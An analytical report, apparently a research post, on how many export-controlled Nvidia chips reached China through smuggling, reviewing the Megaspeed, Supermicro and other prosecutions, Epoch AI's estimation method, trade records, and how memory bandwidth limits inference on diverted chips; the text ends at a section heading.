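The official investigation of Megaspeed predates most of this reporting. The Commerce and Justice departments described its history in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, which appears in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Commerce began looking into possible export violations in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, federal agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, then an executive there. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether there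 was any.

Singapore authorities are separately investigating Megaspeed for corporate fraud and misleading suppliers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Megaspeed denies all wrongdoing and says that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia inspected it repeatedly over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers.

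Those inspections deserve some weight, but the Supermicro case shows how misleading an inspection can be, and one of Megaspeed's three inspectors was also its supplier. Jensen Huang has also acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), and US officials reportedly suspect that she has links with Chinese intelligence. China denies this. Jensen Huang told the Senate that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy.

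Nvidia has become less certain about Megaspeed. In November 2025, it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. In early November 2026, it still said it had "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the diversion claims. Mollman reported that House members questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. By 3 December, Huang was telling senators that recent reports raised "additional questions about Megaspeed and possible diversion", and he promised that Nvidia would keep investigating.

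This evidence justifies suspicion but is much weaker than the evidence in the Supermicro case. No defendant has admitted anything, and nobody has publicly traced a Megaspeed chip to a Chinese data center.

### Smaller prosecutions and seizures

The largest of the remaining American cases became public on 1 October 2026, when federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California company called EarthMade Computer. The US Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through other countries to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government. He is charged with smuggling, conspiring to violate export controls and conspiring to launder money.

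Prosecutors say the scheme took place in 2023 and 2024 and moved servers through Malaysia and Singapore (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Shipping companies move other people's goods and would not normally pay for servers on this scale, so the bank transfers could have been as useful a warning as any markings on the crates.

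The indictment also allows a rough estimate of the number of chips. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or roughly 8,500 H100e if each held eight H100s.

The case of Hao Global, a Houston company, is smaller but better established, because the company and its owner have pleaded guilty to smuggling. Epoch AI reports that, according to the plea deal, 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China. The US Department of Justice's *‘Operation Gatekeeper’ Disrupts Trafficking Network* describes the wider investigation, in which the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash and took two other businessmen into custody. Prosecutors allege that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a nonexistent brand before the goods left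 the United States.

In a much smaller Florida case, the US Department of Justice alleges that Janford Realtor, a Tampa front company that was never involved in a real estate transaction, bought controlled chips through an Alabama electronics firm and exported them through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors say that 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Gerut reported that law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

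Some transit countries are bringing their own cases. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people with illegally exporting AI servers. The accused again include employees of the manufacturers, one from Nvidia and two from Supermicro, according to SecurityWeek's *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China* (2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers containing B300s entered China. At eight chips each, those 74 servers would hold 592 B300s, or about 1,500 H100e if a B300 counts about the same as a B200. The quantity is small, but these are among Nvidia's fastest chips.

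In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use the servers they were buying. The charges concern false statements under Singapore's law, so prosecutors could win the case without proving that any chip reached China. Two entries in Epoch's list of diversion cases correspond to this prosecution, and together they total about 15,600 H100s worth $390 million.

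Malaysia seized 30 servers in October 2026. The authorities have not said where the servers were going, so the seizure can't yet count as evidence of smuggling to China. At eight chips per server, the seizure would involve only 240 chips.

### Sales inside China

Reporters investigating the Chinese side of the trade have found much larger quantities than most of the court cases involve. In the best-known investigation, published in July 2025, the Financial Times found that Chinese sellers had handled more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in the roughly three months after the United States restricted the H20. One seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of this. Epoch estimates that $1 billion corresponds to about 24,000 chips, slightly more than half of them B200s, equivalent to around 44,000 H100s.

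These chips can't simply be added to those in the court cases, because the two groups may overlap. The three months began in April 2025, when Company-1 was allegedly sending its largest shipments to China, and the Financial Times repeatedly named Supermicro as a maker of the servers on sale, including those sold by Gate of the Era. Epoch AI notes that the size of the overlap is unknown. Some of the chips probably came from elsewhere, because Dell and Asus servers were also on the market.

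The Financial Times finding and the Supermicro indictment still make each other considerably more credible. Journalists looking at sellers in China and investigators looking at a buyer in Southeast Asia found surges in B200 servers that occurred at about the same time, and the journalists published eight months before prosecutors made their charges public. If Company-1's servers had stayed in its warehouses, the Chinese sellers would have needed another source for theirs.

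Earlier reporting described individual brokers, some under pseudonyms. One who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of about 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia insisted on sending staff to check the installation. Another, "Mike", handled about 4,800 chips that cost $180 million from the manufacturer and sold for $230 million, a markup of 28%. Leslie Zhou roughly doubled the price of about 2,000 chips, from $50 million to $103 million. No court has tested these accounts, which depend heavily on what brokers told reporters and on documents such as sales contracts.

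Many sales were much smaller. A Shenzhen merchant moved 60 A100s and a college student moved six. One vendor told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, while another described a single order for 2,000. Small sales could still come from large schemes, because a broker who gets a thousand servers from one pass-through company can sell them a few at a time. This is one reason the number of sellers in China is a poor guide to the number of separate supply routes.

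### Two cases make up most of the known volume

The table below compares the main cases. The H100e figures are Epoch's, except those for EarthMade and Taiwan, which are the rough conversions above.

| Case | What prosecutors or reporters say | H100e, approximate | Legal status, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supermicro | Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers; at least $510 million worth went to China in April and May 2025 | 141,000 | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
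| Megaspeed | Imported at least 136,000 GPUs; Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 | 111,000 | Criminal investigation, no charges announced; company denies wrongdoing |
| Singapore fraud case | Servers worth about $390 million | 15,600 | Three men charged with fraud |
| EarthMade | Servers worth more than $300 million | 8,500 | Owner charged |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | 1,800 | Company and owner pleaded guilty |
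| Taiwan | 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China | 1,500 | Nine people charged |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s reached China | 130 | Defendants charged |
| Financial Times investigation | More than $1 billion in sales over three months | 44,000, possibly overlapping with Supermicro | Press report |

The diversion cases Epoch listed in April 2026 total about 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 252,000 of that, or 89%. Adding the EarthMade and Taiwanese server cases, which became public later, lowers their share only to about 86%.

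The known total therefore depends heavily on what happened in these two cases. If only half of Company-1's servers reached China and all of Megaspeed's missing chips turn up in Malaysian warehouses, Epoch's total falls from 282,000 H100e to about 100,000, even if every other allegation on the list is true. A further indictment could easily raise the total, since one more company like Company-1 would add more H100e than all the smaller cases in the table combined.

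Very little of the total has been established in court. The clearest example of a quantity in a plea deal is Hao Global's 1,776 chips, which are 0.6% of the 282,000. Sun's plea supports the existence of a much larger scheme. If the $510 million worth of servers had the same mix of chips that Epoch assumes for the whole $2.5 billion, they would come to about 29,000 H100e, probably the best-supported large quantity in the record. The other $2 billion worth depends on the claim that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use what it bought. That inference seems reasonable, but prosecutors have not publicly given shipment figures to support it.

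The concentration may also partly reflect how cases come to light. A company that imports billions of dollars' worth of servers stands out in trade records and in a manufacturer's accounts in a way that a broker moving 200 chips does not. Two or three large companies carried nearly all of the trade that outsiders have seen, but they may have carried a smaller share of the total.

Court records are also slow to appear. David Rybicki of the law firm K&L Gates told Gerut that such investigations usually take years, and that current ones may not produce charges for several more. EarthMade's alleged smuggling took place in 2023 and 2024, but the grand jury did not indict Lui until September 2026. With a similar delay, a scheme that began this year would not become public until 2028 or 2029.

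## How the hidden total is estimated

The cases known by April 2026 involve about 282,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Estimating the total requires guessing how many of those chips reached China and how many others got there undetected. Epoch AI's estimate, the most detailed published, is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The analysts estimated the total in two ways and then combined the results. One method starts with chips leaving the lawful supply chain outside China, and the other starts with the people who sell them inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both points, so both methods estimate the same quantity. Each is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every uncertain input, calculates a total, and repeats this many times to see how widely the totals vary. The calculation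 is simple enough to do by hand with a single mid-range value for each input.

### From alleged cases to a total

The diversion side comes down to one formula,

$$T = \frac{a \, C}{d},$$

where $C$ is the alleged volume, $a$ the share of it that actually reached China, and $d$ the detection rate. $C$ is the 282,000 H100e. It covers cases from 2024 and 2025 and leaves out attempts that are known to have failed.

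For $a$, Epoch AI applies two discounts. The first, for false or exaggerated reports, keeps about 80% of the volume (61% to 94%). The second varies by case. In the simulation, between half and all of Supermicro's servers reach China, as do between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Using the midpoint of both ranges and leaving the smaller cases unadjusted gives about 191,000 H100e. Keeping 80% of that leaves 153,000, which is 54% of the original 282,000, so one half is a reasonable round number for $a$.

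If half the alleged volume arrived, that would be 141,000 H100e, and the total would then depend on the detection rate. These calculations are illustrations, not Epoch's own results.

| Detection rate | Implied total, H100e |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 176,000 |
| 60% | 235,000 |
| 25% | 564,000 |
| 10% | 1,410,000 |

The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the hand calculation is close.

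The 25% figure is an educated guess, based mostly on analogy with other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip diversion also involves financial deception. It adds that detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting a shipment, since catching a repeat offender once can expose years of earlier deliveries. Both points are sensible, but tax authorities can estimate what they normally miss by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, and nobody has published anything similar for buyers of AI chips.

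Epoch also gives two ranges for the detection rate. The main text gives 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a note gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used the range in the note. Models of this kind often use a lognormal distribution, whose median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends. For 10 and 60 that is 24.5, which matches the note, and for 10 and 80 it would be 28. The discrepancy hardly affects the median total but does matter at the low end, where it accounts for the difference between 176,000 and 235,000 in the table above. Even with the narrower range, the detection rate accounts for about two-thirds of the spread on the diversion side (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale).

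A detection rate of 25% would mean that undetected chips outnumber detected ones three to one, which comes to about 420,000 undetected H100e on the sums above. For this to be true, there must be five or six more schemes as large as Supermicro's that nobody has exposed, a couple of hundred unexposed schemes of 2,000 chips each, or some mixture of the two.

Large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones, and a single detection rate does not account for this. Suppose investigators find half of the volume moved by very large schemes and a tenth of the rest. The 126,000 H100e that arrived through the two biggest cases (half of 252,000) would then imply a total of 252,000 from such schemes, and the 15,000 from the smaller cases would imply 150,000. The sum is about 400,000, well below the 564,000 that a flat 25% rate gives. These detection rates are invented, but they show that the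 estimate could fall a lot even if every known case is accepted.

Dividing by a low detection rate also magnifies any mistake in the list. At a rate of 25%, each chip that arrived counts as four. Megaspeed's missing chips contribute about 178,000 H100e to the midpoint estimate, after both discounts, although they may never have left Malaysia. Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more of Megaspeed's warehouses, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). If that is right and Megaspeed is removed from the list entirely, the midpoint estimate falls from 612,000 to about 434,000 H100e.

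The discount applied to the Supermicro case, however, may be too large. Grunewald notes that the $2.5 billion of servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This supports the prosecutors' claim that the Southeast Asian buyer could not have used what it bought.

### Counting the sellers

The resale side ignores how the chips left the supply chain. It multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then allows for chips that never pass through a vendor:

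$$T = \frac{V \, q}{s}.$$

Here $V$ is the number of vendors, $q$ the yearly volume of each and $s$ the share of smuggled chips that vendors handle.

For 2024, Epoch AI took the ranges for $V$ and $q$ from the earlier CNAS study. There were probably between 38 and 150 vendors, and a vendor sold between 204 and 12,000 chips. Because these ranges are so wide, a sensible midpoint is again the square root of the two ends multiplied together, which gives about 75 vendors and 1,565 chips per vendor. Multiplying them gives 118,000 chips. The analysts think vendors and brokers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, and dividing by 0.82 gives 144,000 chips for the year. Like the sums for the diversion side, this calculation is an illustration.

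An estimate based on a typical vendor's 1,565 chips probably understates the simulation's total, because a handful of vendors selling ten thousand chips each can account for much of the trade even when most sell a few hundred. If vendors' volumes follow a lognormal distribution over the stated range, the average is about 2,700 chips, and the total for 2024 rises to almost 250,000.

Which of the two sums is more accurate depends on how closely the vendors' volumes move together. If they all rose and fell together, one draw could represent the whole market, the median would be about 144,000, and the range would be very wide. If each vendor varied independently, high and low volumes would largely cancel out, the total would be closer to 250,000, and the range would be far too narrow. Epoch chose something in between, combining a shock that all vendors share with some individual variation.

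Reporters published fewer counts of vendors in 2025, so the model uses a wider range for that year, 20 to 200, with a slightly lower midpoint than the 2024 range. For the months when the United States had restricted the H20, the model also allows for much larger dealers, including some as big as Gate of the Era, by assuming that one vendor in a hundred sold at a rate of more than 40,000 chips a year. Any increase in the resale estimate for 2025 therefore comes from bigger dealers, faster chips and a wider range, not from evidence that there were more sellers.

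The 82% is the weakest of the three inputs. Epoch AI gives a range of 57% to 96%, reasoning that China's gray market is large and that every known diversion case went through middlemen. But reporters found the vendors because vendors have to advertise for customers. A company that imports chips for its own use through its own shell company doesn't need to advertise. The analysts acknowledge this difference, and because of it, the absence of known cases of this kind is weak evidence that they are rare. The illustrative total for 2024 would be 207,000 chips at 57% and 123,000 at 96%.

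The resale figure can also include the same chip more than once. Brokers sell to other brokers, so if a batch of servers is sold three times before it reaches a data center, three sellers can truthfully report the same volume to a journalist. Sellers also have reason to exaggerate to potential customers. Both errors would make the resale figure too high, while a hidden market of direct importers would make it too low.

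### How averaging narrows the range

The two sides give fairly similar answers, as the table shows.

| | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 8.9 |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million | 10 |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 5.5 |

Epoch AI notes that the two distributions overlap substantially. This isn't a demanding test, because ranges this wide would overlap even if one median were several times the other.

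To combine them, the computer repeatedly takes one draw from each side and averages the pair, giving the diversion side more weight because indictments state specific quantities. An extremely high draw on one side usually meets an ordinary draw on the other, so the averages bunch together. If $w$ is the weight on diversion, $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviations of the two sides and $\rho$ the correlation between them, the variance of the average is

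$$\sigma^2 = w^2\sigma_D^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_R^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_D\sigma_R.$$

Averaging two estimates with equal weights and equal spreads reduces the standard deviation by 29% if they are uncorrelated, and not at all if they are perfectly correlated. The combined median is closer to the resale figure, even though diversion has more weight, because both distributions have long upper tails and the occasional huge draw raises many of the averages.

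Epoch's account of its method doesn't give a correlation between errors on the two sides. Two independent lognormal distributions with the published medians and intervals, averaged with an assumed 60% weight on diversion, give a median of about 660,000 and an interval from about 290,000 to 1.5 million. This almost exactly matches the published result, so the model evidently treats the errors as independent.

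Treating the two estimates as independent is defensible. The five cases that appear on both lists total only about 9,000 H100e, or 3% of the alleged diversion, and the main uncertainties differ, so an error in the detection rate would not affect the vendor count. But averaging is the right procedure for two noisy measurements of the same quantity. If one of the methods might be broken, it would be better to pick a method at random for each draw and keep its answer. A rough calculation of that kind gives an interval from about 190,000 to 1.9 million, with a median near 600,000. Anyone planning for bad cases should probably use this wider range.

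### Three estimates with the same ancestors

Epoch compared its result with two earlier estimates. The first, by Grunewald and Fist at CNAS, covers only 2024. Their model has two pathways. In one, smugglers use shell companies to buy fairly small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, they set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large volumes directly from server makers or chip makers, and re-export some of them. The median estimate for both pathways combined was about 140,000 chips.

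CNAS published the model in June 2025, nine months before prosecutors described Company-1, and the second pathway fits the allegations about both Company-1 and Megaspeed quite well. This suggests that CNAS understood the trade, though it doesn't confirm the model's numbers.

The second estimate comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to add up every source of computing available to Chinese companies. Its figure for smuggled chips is 452,000 H100e. (Epoch dates the estimate to April 2025, but this must be a slip, since it takes account of the Supermicro charges of March 2026.)

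| Estimate | What it covers | Median | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | about 140,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | H100e smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | H100e smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Each median lies well inside the other estimators' intervals, but this agreement mainly shows that people who start from the same press reports and make similar assumptions get similar totals. ChinaTalk used the CNAS median for 2024 unchanged and added its own 312,000 H100e for 2025, from a simulation that it describes as similar to the CNAS one. Epoch's resale side uses the CNAS ranges for vendors and volumes, which is why the hand calculation above gives 144,000 chips for 2024, almost the same as the original 140,000.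 Epoch and ChinaTalk also both relied on the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times investigation of July 2025, and Epoch thanks all three of the earlier estimators for their comments.

For the whole period, Epoch AI estimates 466,000 chips and puts the comparable count from the other two at 378,000, a gap of less than a quarter, but its figure in H100e is 47% higher. The rest of the H100e gap comes from assumptions about which chips the smugglers bought. Epoch thinks H100s and H200s made up about 83% of the 2024 total, against 67% for CNAS, and that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s.

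ChinaTalk's sum counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e, even though the CNAS model assumed that about a third were slower A100s. Epoch converts the same chips to 103,000 H100e, and using that figure would reduce ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

Single events strongly affect both later estimates. Before news of the Supermicro case, ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. The indictment in that case raised the median by 30%, to 312,000, and the author warns that every new data point can change the result "wildly".

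### Malaysian trade records

Customs data offer a better test because they do not depend on vendor counts or detection rates. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Epoch AI's Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion worth.

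Smuggling would produce this pattern. A smuggler has to deceive officials in the country the goods are leaving, because the United States might otherwise find out. The importer has much less to hide when the goods arrive, and can declare the servers correctly.

Two seizures in Malaysia show how export records can be inaccurate. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that in June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 72 servers, worth about $13 million, awaiting re-export with papers describing them as computer parts. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October they stopped another shipment, which its owners had declared as electric components. If either shipment had got through, Malaysia's statistics would not have counted it as a server export.

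The gap between the two records is $3.2 billion. Epoch's figures work out to about $17,700 per H100e in the Supermicro case and about $25,000 for the older H100s in the Singapore fraud case. At those prices, $3.2 billion would buy 130,000 to 180,000 H100e, or 20% to 27% of Epoch's median for the whole trade. This is a plausible share for one country, given that the listed routes also include Thailand, Taiwan, Singapore, Vietnam and India.

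Two countries' trade records can also disagree for other reasons. Import values usually include freight and insurance. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they were sent first, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore may appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Goods passing through a free trade zone may never enter the export statistics. The "servers" category also includes many machines with no AI chips. None of these seems likely to explain a sixfold difference alone, but together they could explain part of it. If the Chinese values include the gray market's markup, the same dollar total also represents fewer chips.

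The $3.2 billion gap supports the lower part of Epoch's range better than the middle. Even if all of it represents smuggled chips, and the diverted Supermicro servers, worth $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, all took other routes, the total would be about 180,000 to 320,000 H100e. Reaching 660,000 would still require large flows through other countries, or through Malaysia in shipments that neither country's customs service recorded as servers. Similar comparisons for Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore would be useful.

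Records of goods entering Malaysia are less helpful. Taiwan exported about $1.87 billion worth of computer systems there in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. That one month's total was more than half the two-year gap. But Malaysia was also building real data centers, some of them for Chinese tenants renting computing lawfully. The export category also covers more than AI servers, and the data can't show how many of the machines later left Malaysia.

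### Records that name the chips

Some investigators have searched for individual shipments whose paperwork names a restricted chip. C4ADS found 50 such shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. Chinese universities and research institutions made documented purchases of 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), an earlier analysis of export data, also traced restricted chips to China through Vietnam and Malaysia.

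The 50 shipments come to 0.4% of the Malaysian trade gap, but that small share is not evidence that smuggling is marginal, because the searches could find only smugglers who named the chip on the documents. The amount found this way has no fixed relation to the total amount smuggled.

The university purchases have a similar limitation, because public institutions have to publish tenders but private companies, which probably buy most of the chips, don't. The records do show who some of the buyers are. Most of the institutions that C4ADS identified have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry, and the chips came bundled in multimillion-dollar contracts with companies that lacked the relevant credentials. The records also show a price of $1.7 million for 56 chips, or about $30,000 each. That is close to what an H200 costs in the United States, so these buyers don't seem to have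 paid the markups that brokers describe.

### Online listings

CNAS found 132 Chinese listings for controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips in listings for whole servers and 400 in listings for separate cards. Taken literally, these claims imply a much larger total of about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024.

The researchers distrusted that total, and comparing it with the flow of chips suggests why. If 140,000 chips entered China in 2024, 100,000 unsold chips would have been more than eight months' supply in a market where customers were supposedly desperate. More likely, several brokers advertised the same servers, or sellers listed what they thought they could obtain. It is also possible that far more than 140,000 chips were arriving. The search was not exhaustive, and large deals may never appear on a public website.

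The listings, some of which included photographs of the goods, are good evidence of an open market with many sellers but a poor measure of its volume. CNAS also mentions a Chinese start-up founder's 2024 estimate that the country had more than 100,000 H100s, but one person's impression of the market adds little to the sellers' own claims.

### Subtracting the known from the total

In principle, a simpler method is to find out how much AI computing China has and subtract everything it bought lawfully or made itself. The remainder must be smuggled.

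ChinaTalk nearly had the necessary figures. Its supply-side count put Chinese companies' total at 2.8 million H100e: about 460,000 from lawful imports, 452,000 from smuggling, 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers and just over a million rented abroad. A colleague separately estimated the total from how much computing Chinese models needed and got nearly the same number.

That agreement is encouraging for the total but barely tests the smuggling figure. The sum would stay within the total's interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million if smuggled chips were removed altogether, which would lower it to about 2.4 million, or doubled, which would raise it to about 3.3 million.

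A reader of the article pointed to an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is $10^{15}$ operations per second). If the officials meant 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half its 8-bit rate, this is about 1.6 million H100e. Subtracting lawful imports and domestic chips leaves around 240,000 H100e, a little below Epoch's range. If they meant 8-bit operations, the total is 800,000 H100e, which is less than the lawful and domestic chips alone, so the estimate of smuggled chips would be negative. The method is not ready for use because its result depends so heavily on a definition the speech did not state.

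Subtraction fails at the global level too. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the organisation corrected its chip ownership data in April 2026 after finding that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The error had inflated the world total by about a million H100e, which is only 5% of the total but more than the median estimate for smuggling. Two weeks later Epoch added its smuggling estimate to the same ownership data, so a match between the two would no longer be independent confirmation.

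### Evidence since April 2026

Several cases have come to light since Epoch compiled its list. The EarthMade and Taiwanese cases add roughly 10,000 H100e. Authorities have also charged a Chinese national over 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips each, those servers would hold about 7,300 chips. New cases equal to 6% of the old list are consistent with any detection rate in the plausible range.

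A much larger claim appeared in November 2026, when The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* described a network of companies connected to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, through which at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips had gone to China. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* put the number at about 240,000 banned chips, mostly H100s and H200s. The two figures are at least consistent, since they imply about $31,000 per chip.

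If all 240,000 chips physically reached China and none was already on Epoch's list, this one report nearly doubles the known volume. In that case, either the true total is much higher than 660,000, or investigators have now found most of it. Adding 240,000 to the 141,000 from the hand calculation gives 381,000, which is 58% of Epoch's median. Dividing 381,000 by the old detection rate of 25% would give 1.5 million, but that can't be quite right, because a discovery this large is a reason to think the rate has gone up.

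Both conditions are doubtful. Grunewald says it is unclear how much of the $7.5 billion overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026), a Korean broadcaster reported that the network supplied chips or access to their computing power, but did not establish how much had physically reached China. Rented chips in Malaysia don't belong in a smuggling estimate. The count also rests on press sources, not an indictment. For now, the report is a reason to take the upper half of Epoch's range more seriously, but it is too uncertain to put into the formula.

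### What would narrow the range

The easiest way to improve the estimate would be to count Megaspeed's chips properly. Tom's Hardware reported that the company at the center of the controversy over Jensen Huang, evidently Megaspeed, has announced an audit of all its restricted chips. A total alone would not settle much, given how Company-1 allegedly fooled its inspectors. If an outsider checked a list of serial numbers against the running machines, the result could either confirm the Megaspeed case or remove it from the estimate entirely.

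Investigators could also find out how many of the chips that the Financial Times saw on sale in mid-2025 came from Company-1. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ items with $m$ in common, the total is about

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

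The newspaper found about 44,000 H100e, and the best-supported part of the Supermicro indictment covers about 29,000 from the same months. An overlap of 20,000 between the two would suggest that about 64,000 H100e entered China in that period, while an overlap of 5,000 would suggest about 255,000. The true total would probably be somewhat higher than these estimates because the two searches were not fully independent, as both were likely to notice a very large scheme. Even so, prosecutors may already have the serial numbers and invoices needed for a rough answer.

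Better records would improve estimates for later years. CNAS proposed that exporters notify BIS whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership, that American intelligence agencies make chip smuggling a priority, and that informants receive a share of the penalties. Each measure would provide information without relying on journalists to find brokers willing to talk.

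None of this measures the detection rate directly. That would require checking whether the chips are still there at a random sample of the companies in Southeast Asia that have bought large numbers of controlled chips, including companies nobody suspects. The checks would show how much diversion ordinary enforcement misses, at least among large buyers. If they put the detection rate between 20% and 30%, the illustrative total of 564,000 H100e would have a range of only 470,000 to 705,000.

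## How much inference a diverted chip can deliver

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e is based on the diverted chips' combined peak arithmetic speed. Inference often depends more on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, so these chips could deliver much more or much less inference than 660,000 H100s would.

### Why peak arithmetic misjudges inference

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips have to read from memory both the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and the stored context, which holds intermediate results for everything earlier in the session. The arithmetic they then do on this data is fairly light.

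*InferenceX Articles*, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, includes an example of how memory speed limits inference. To generate one token with the Chinese model GLM-5, stored at four bits per weight, a server must read about 21 GB from memory. A server with eight B200s can read 64 terabytes a second, so a single user can get at most about 3,047 tokens a second. The chips could compute far more than that. At four bits each, 21 GB holds 42 billion weights, and each takes about two operations, or 84 billion operations per token. Eight B200s can perform about $4 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second, enough for nearly half a million tokens. With one user, the server therefore runs at less than 1% of its peak computing speed.

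Operators get around this by serving many requests together. For a batch of $b$ requests, the time to generate one token for each is at least

$$t = \max\left(\frac{W + bK}{M},\ \frac{2Pb}{R}\right),$$

where $W$ is the weight data the batch needs, $K$ the stored context of one request, $M$ the memory bandwidth, $P$ the number of weights each token uses and $R$ the arithmetic speed. A bigger batch spreads the cost of reading $W$ over more requests, but every request adds its own context, which fills up the memory. Most large models are also now "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through a few of many sub-networks, so a batch of unrelated requests needs more of the weights than a single one does. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, builds a fuller model that adds the bandwidth and delays of the network between chips.

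H100e is a fairer measure when a model reads a long prompt for the first time, because the chips can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. But software agents mostly reread material they have already processed. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions with contexts of up to a million tokens. Chips can reuse stored results for more than 95% of that context.

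The table shows that memory has improved unevenly. The memory sizes come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, except for the A100's. The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the GB300 belongs to the next one, Blackwell. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72.

| Chip | H100e | Memory per chip | Bandwidth, terabytes/s | Memory per server or rack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
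| A100 (larger version) | 0.3 | 80 GB | 2.0 | 640 GB |
| H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.35 | 640 GB |
| H200 | 1 | 141 GB | 4.8 | 1,128 GB |
| B200 | 2.5 | 180 GB | 8 | 1,440 GB |
| B300 | 2.5 | 268 GB | 8 | 2,144 GB |
| GB300, 72-chip rack | 2.5 | 278 GB | 8 | 20,000 GB |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, takes up 800 GB at four bits per weight. It is too large for one H100 server, but it fits on an H200 server with about 330 GB left for users' contexts. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up 1,400 GB, which fits on a B200 server but leaves almost no room for context. Two chips with the same H100e score can therefore deliver very different amounts of inference on a large model.

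### The Inference Performance Index

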